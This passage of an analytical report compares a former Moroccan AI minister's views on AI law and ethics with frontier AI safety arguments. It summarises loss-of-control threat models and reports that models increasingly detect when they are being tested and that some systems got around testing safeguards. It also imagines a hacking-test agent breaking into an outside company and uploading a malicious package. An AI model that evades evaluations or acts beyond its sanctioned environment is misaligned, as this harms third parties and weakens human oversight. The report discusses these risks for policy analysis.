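On 20 July 2026, less than two weeks after Geneva, Le360's *Souveraineté numérique* relayed a newspaper report that El Fallah Seghrouchni had said the bill was struggling to get through because it bothered many people, and that she was fighting for it. The article does not identify the opponents. In Geneva, she had said the gap between technology and law existed mainly because AI is hard to understand, but by her own account the obstacle at home was at least partly political.

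El Fallah Seghrouchni was already citing the GDPR and praising Chile's constitutional reform in 2021, and she was still promoting design principles while her bill was under review, so the record doesn't show her switching from ethical principles to law. Nor does she argue in this record that voluntary rules would be enough. In a July 2026 column, *Le Maroc de la citoyenneté numérique a besoin d'une nouvelle génération*, Jraifi also called for new digital laws and asked whether Morocco's legal framework was keeping pace with its technology.

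### Morocco after the change of government

Law 09-08 remains in force. Digital X.0 had not become law when she left office in October 2026, and her successor, Ahmed Rahhou, has said the government is still considering and discussing his own AI law. He may reuse parts of her text, but he did not commit to it in the statements Hespress reported in November.

The proposal for a national AI agency came from people other than El Fallah Seghrouchni. According to Chaker's *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l'IA* (2026), Hanaa Belkheir explained the case for it in June 2026. In Morocco, a *proposition de loi* is a bill from members of parliament, not the government. It is unclear whether anyone in the parliament elected in September will take up the proposal.

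Rahhou's plan sorts uses of AI into forbidden, regulated and free. Regulated uses would need monitoring, a declaration or prior authorisation. Exploiting someone's voice or image without consent would be an offence. Hespress reports that he told a parliamentary committee that banning AI tools outright would be the most dangerous option, because people would keep using them without guidance.

The law would place no obligations on the global companies that supply AI, since in his view they only provide a service. He said that other jurisdictions with AI laws, including the EU, had also moved toward regulating use. This is only partly true of the EU. Its AI Act regulates uses, but it also binds the companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

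The difference matters a great deal for El Fallah Seghrouchni's main concern. A law on use can punish somebody who clones a neighbour's voice to defraud his family. But if a chatbot gradually makes a child dependent on it, the child is the user, and nobody in Morocco has misused anything. The company that designed the product made the relevant choices, and Rahhou's law, as he describes it, would not regulate that company.

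### The case for principles and the case for law

Ethical principles are quicker to agree on than binding law. 193 states accepted UNESCO's Recommendation two years after the decision to draft it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on jobs, credit or public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

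Principles also suit a country that buys most of its AI from abroad. The EU can set conditions for foreign companies because few of them would give up a market of about 450 million people. Morocco's market is less than a tenth of that size, and a company might well withhold a product there rather than redesign it. A small country that copies the EU's law also needs inspectors and technical experts to apply it, and El Fallah Seghrouchni told IDM that Morocco lacks AI specialists. In Geneva, Sasha Luccioni, who has created energy labels for AI models, made a related case for starting with transparency. She suggested measuring models' impact before banning those with bad grades, since governments may struggle to put regulation into practice while there is so much resistance to it.

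But even if a small country chooses principles, its companies can still face binding law abroad. A Moroccan company that sells a recruitment system in France must meet the European rules, as El Fallah Seghrouchni's remark about exports implies. Without a Moroccan law, the company could owe French job applicants protections that it does not owe Moroccan applicants.

The main argument for binding law concerns what happens when someone ignores a principle. Zachary Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) asked the Geneva session for red lines, meaning clear prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. He also asked for a right to remedy, with an accountable actor whom people can challenge. He argued that red lines are not radical, because a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution supports them and UNESCO's Recommendation already excludes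 social scoring and mass surveillance. Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, called for binding standards on AI and surveillance technology, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international humanitarian law.

Both texts Lampell relies on are non-binding. They support his claim that states already agree on some limits, but such an agreement settles little. Morocco, for example, was among the states that adopted UNESCO's text in 2021, yet five years later its minister for AI told Hespress only that the country would probably not adopt social scoring.

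The EU's AI Act suggests that the choice between ethical principles and binding law depends on what kind of law a country wants. The Act's prohibitions are short, and they applied from February 2025, six months after it entered into force. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The detailed duties for high-risk systems have been delayed repeatedly, partly because the technical standards that companies need are late. A country like Morocco could plausibly enact a few prohibitions and a right to human review soon, and rely on guidance for the rest until it has the staff to enforce more. This would require far less expertise than checking every high-risk system before release, though it would not satisfy people who want those checks.

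### Whether she has endorsed a ban

El Fallah Seghrouchni did not call for a ban on any particular type of AI in the interviews, the op-ed or the Geneva remarks. She came closest when she demanded that algorithms never operate autonomously in matters of rights. This would forbid autonomous use of AI in public decisions about rights, but the systems would remain legal as long as a human is in charge. Her praise for UNESCO's framework implies some sympathy for its exclusion of social scoring and mass surveillance, though she did not single out those limits.

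The AI Act closely addresses her main concern. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age. A regulator can apply these rules without examining anyone's brain activity, but must still show that the technique impairs people's ability to decide, or exploits their vulnerability, and that significant harm is likely. The bans had applied for 17 months when she spoke in Geneva, but she cited Chile's precedent instead.

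## How her view compares with frontier AI safety

Frontier AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, including loss of human control over them. People in this field share El Fallah Seghrouchni's worries about opaque models and autonomous agents. But they worry about harm to whole societies, while her examples mostly concern a consumer, a child or a citizen dealing with a public office.

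### The case for testing and limits before release

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, set out the argument in a 2023 post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He starts from the idea that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. Such a computer would probably overtake people, because it would have more memory and exchange information much faster. If its goals did not fully match human welfare and it could act unchecked, it could cause a catastrophe. Bengio acknowledges that AI scientists disagree deeply about this danger and that some consider it a distraction.

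*FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* defines an AI as "superdangerous" if it outperforms people at a vast range of tasks and would seriously threaten humanity if it had harmful goals. An AI can meet this definition without having such goals, which is why testers look for dangerous abilities even in a model that seems well behaved. The goals could come from a malicious user or arise by accident in training.

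Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contribute. Its second edition, from February 2026, says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that a model would help a novice make biological weapons. It says that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

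The report makes no policy recommendations, so the calls for limits come from other sources. In 2023 an open letter that Bengio signed asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. The pause would not have applied to other AI research or to systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits with robust enforcement. Some developers also want outside control. One of Anthropic's worries was that models could train their own successors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

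### Her record on extreme risk, weapons and the AI summits

El Fallah Seghrouchni has made no known public statement on superintelligence, human extinction or the 2023 letter. This doesn't show that she dismisses such dangers. Interviewers mostly asked her about other topics, and she may have discussed extreme risks in lectures that left no record.

The same is true of autonomous weapons, although she attended a conference on military technology in November 2024, a month after her appointment. The programme in *Emerging Military Technologies vis-a-vis Human Rights Concerns* (2024), published by Morocco's Royal Institute for Strategic Studies (IRES), lists her in two sessions and the closing panel. The participants' proposals included explicit rules on human oversight of weapons, similar to what she later asked for in public services, but the summary attributes no remark to her.

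Morocco's official positions and actions are better documented, but they do not reveal her own view. According to IRES, the country supports a legal instrument under the 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Morocco's submission to the UN on military AI deliberately leaves out lethal autonomous weapons to consider other military uses. In June 2026 Morocco organised a debate in Geneva on AI and disarmament, which covered human control and autonomous weapons (Kerboute (2026), in *IA et désarmement*). Its armed forces have also signed an agreement with the French company Harmattan AI to produce autonomous defence systems in Morocco, according to Yabiladi's *Morocco FAR signs deal with Harmattan AI for autonomous defense systems*. "Autonomous" can include systems that a person supervises, so the deal does not necessarily conflict with Morocco's diplomatic position.

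She led Morocco's delegations to the AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later. The state news agency MAP reports in *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* (2025) that she saw the Paris summit as a platform for initiatives that demystify AI and make it more accessible. Morocco was a founding member of one of these initiatives, Current AI, which promotes AI "of general interest". The government also signed the summit's declaration, which 7news summarises as a commitment to accessible, ethical and safe AI and to avoiding monopolies.

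In New Delhi she warned of widening inequality, technological dependency and the loss of digital sovereignty. She said AI "must not become an invisible frontier" between those who have computing power, data and talent and those who do not, according to Le7tv's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Highlights in New Delhi Morocco’s Vision*. Her reported remarks at both summits concern people and countries that AI might leave behind.

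### What the two views share

In Geneva, El Fallah Seghrouchni stressed the opacity of large models. This is also a problem for frontier safety testers, who cannot read a model's goals from its parameters and have to infer them from its behaviour. She worries about chains of agents with no human behind the final decision, and the loss of control that Bengio describes also begins with a system that acts while nobody checks. Both conclude that people must keep authority over machines.

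Both also worry about manipulation, but for different reasons. Bengio lists persuasion and manipulation among the skills that could make an AI superdangerous, alongside strategic reasoning, hacking and inventing new technologies. He sees manipulation as a way for a system to gain power, whereas she sees the manipulation of a person's mind as the harm itself. A test of how far a model can change people's beliefs without their noticing would be useful to both.

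Testing before release has support among human rights advocates too. At her Geneva panel, David Lametti described a proposed Canadian law that would require chatbots to be proven safe before children could use them, according to the United Nations transcript. Elsewhere at the Dialogue, experts discussed a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account by the German political foundation FES, describes a study launched there that compared the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. The study found common ground on evaluating models before release and reporting incidents.

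### Whether present harms should come first

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that society should address more urgent harms first, especially as researchers have limited resources. It also cites signs that progress was slowing, though the models of 2026 have made that evidence out of date. El Fallah Seghrouchni has not ranked present harms against extreme risks, but the harms she describes are current or near-term. Her emphasis makes sense for a country short of AI specialists, where an expert who checks benefit decisions has no time to test models for hacking skills.

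The Global Call for AI Red Lines rejects the ranking, and its 2025 press release presents disinformation and engineered pandemics as parts of one escalating danger. Waiting is also impractical because legislation is slow. The EU needed more than three years to turn a proposal into the AI Act, so a government that starts only when severe harm is visible will probably be too late. Developers and a few well-funded institutes already test the most capable models, so Morocco could avoid much of the conflict over resources by relying on their results while its own experts work on public services.

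### Harm that redress cannot repair

The right to timely redress works well for a wrongly refused benefit, since the office can pay the arrears. It works badly for deaths, and it gives companies too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk each year that its model causes $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would leave society better off by an expected $15 billion a year, but the company would be worse off by at least $4 billion a year if it paid for the safeguard.

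El Fallah Seghrouchni's main concern raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If an algorithm has changed how a child thinks and feels, compensation does not undo the change, even if somebody notices the harm. Her argument about inner harm therefore supports prevention more strongly than redress. She asks for some prevention, since "responsibility by design" and the ban on autonomous decisions about rights both apply before anyone is hurt. But she has not asked for developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, which her worry about children seems to require.

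A preventive test can also do harm if it wrongly blocks a model that would have helped patients or pupils, and these people are even harder to identify than victims of manipulation. This is a good reason to reserve the strictest tests for models that could cause irreversible harm.

### Users, builders and AI made in Morocco

Her three obligations fall mostly on the organisation that deploys AI agents. Frontier AI safety puts the main duty on developers, because only they can test a model before anyone else has it and decide not to release it. The declaration that governments and AI companies backed in Paris on 9 November 2026 follows this approach. Teige (2026) writes in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the declaration places a particular obligation on those who build the models. Its supporters promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something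 serious goes wrong.

Duties on deployers suit a country like Morocco because it can impose them on its own ministries without a foreign company's consent. In the longer term, El Fallah Seghrouchni wanted Morocco to build AI as well. In New Delhi she said it wanted to contribute "not as a mere user of technology" but as an actor and producer. Her roadmap, AI Made in Morocco, included a national framework for responsible AI, a sovereign cloud, shared platforms, research, and uses in health, farming and public services. The training target was 22,500 graduates a year in digital fields by 2027, up from 8,000. By September 2026 the roadmap was producing its first results, according to *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d’IA* (Mokhliss, 2026).

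She argued for this mainly on grounds of sovereignty and development, but there is also a good safety argument for it. A ministry that runs its own model can keep the version it needs to rerun a disputed decision. Moroccan courts also have jurisdiction over a Moroccan developer. People who have trained a model are much better placed to question a foreign company's safety tests, even if their own model is far less capable.

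None of this would contain a dangerous model built in California or China, since a cyberattack or an engineered virus crosses borders whether or not Morocco has its own AI. But countries that use AI have some influence over foreign developers. The experts in Geneva pointed to these countries' leverage through their markets, energy and procurement, and to the landmine ban as a treaty that small and medium-sized states helped to win. Morocco could refuse to buy models without published safety tests. This would have little effect if Morocco did it alone, but it might have more if a group of buyers did it together.

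### A break-in during a cybersecurity test

An imagined accident can test both approaches. An outside firm is measuring how well a developer's new AI agent can hack. The firm tells the agent that the whole network is a simulation, but has mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. The agent ignores signs that its surroundings are real, breaks into an unrelated company's system, and uploads a malicious package to a public software repository.

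Structured documentation, the first of El Fallah Seghrouchni's obligations, would help investigators find out what happened and warn the company. But a log can help stop an incident only if a person or a program reads it while the test is running. Her causal graph would show two causes, the open connection and the agent's reckless behaviour. If the connection had been closed, the same behaviour would have stayed inside the test, and a more careful agent would probably have done no harm even with the connection open. The testing firm should answer for the connection and the developer for the behaviour, so duties on deployers alone would address only one of the two causes.

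A named human with the power to stop the test might not use that power, because someone who believed the network was sealed would mistake a successful break-in for a good score. That person would be more useful before the test, if the job included checking the connection and refusing to start until it was closed.

Redress works fairly well for the break-in, because the company can add up what the investigation and repairs cost. It is less adequate for the malicious package, since deleting it from the repository does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The company also had no part in the test, so obligations that cover only agents in public services would not help it.

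Only containment could keep the agent out of outside systems however it behaved. That means running such tests on machines with no route to the internet, and automatically cutting the power or the connection if a model reaches an unknown address. An accident like this would also be awkward for advocates of frontier safety, because the harm would come from the kind of testing they recommend. Tests can reveal recklessness before customers encounter it, but the safety of a hacking test depends on the network around it.

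### The September 2026 call for human control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It opens by citing recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

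The supporters want mandatory testing and shared incident reporting, and they raise the possibility of a UN-backed institution to set safety standards (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). Both had signed the New Delhi summit's statement on trustworthy AI, along with more than 80 other countries, but the statement contains no binding commitments (The Brussels Times, *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*).

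It is unclear whether Morocco joined the September call. *World leaders want AI to remain under human control* (El Khyat, 2026), an article in the Casablanca newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters. It does not mention Morocco, which a Moroccan journalist probably would have included if the country had signed at the launch. El Fallah Seghrouchni was still a minister then, but a signature would have expressed the government's position, not necessarily hers, and she is not known to have commented on the call.
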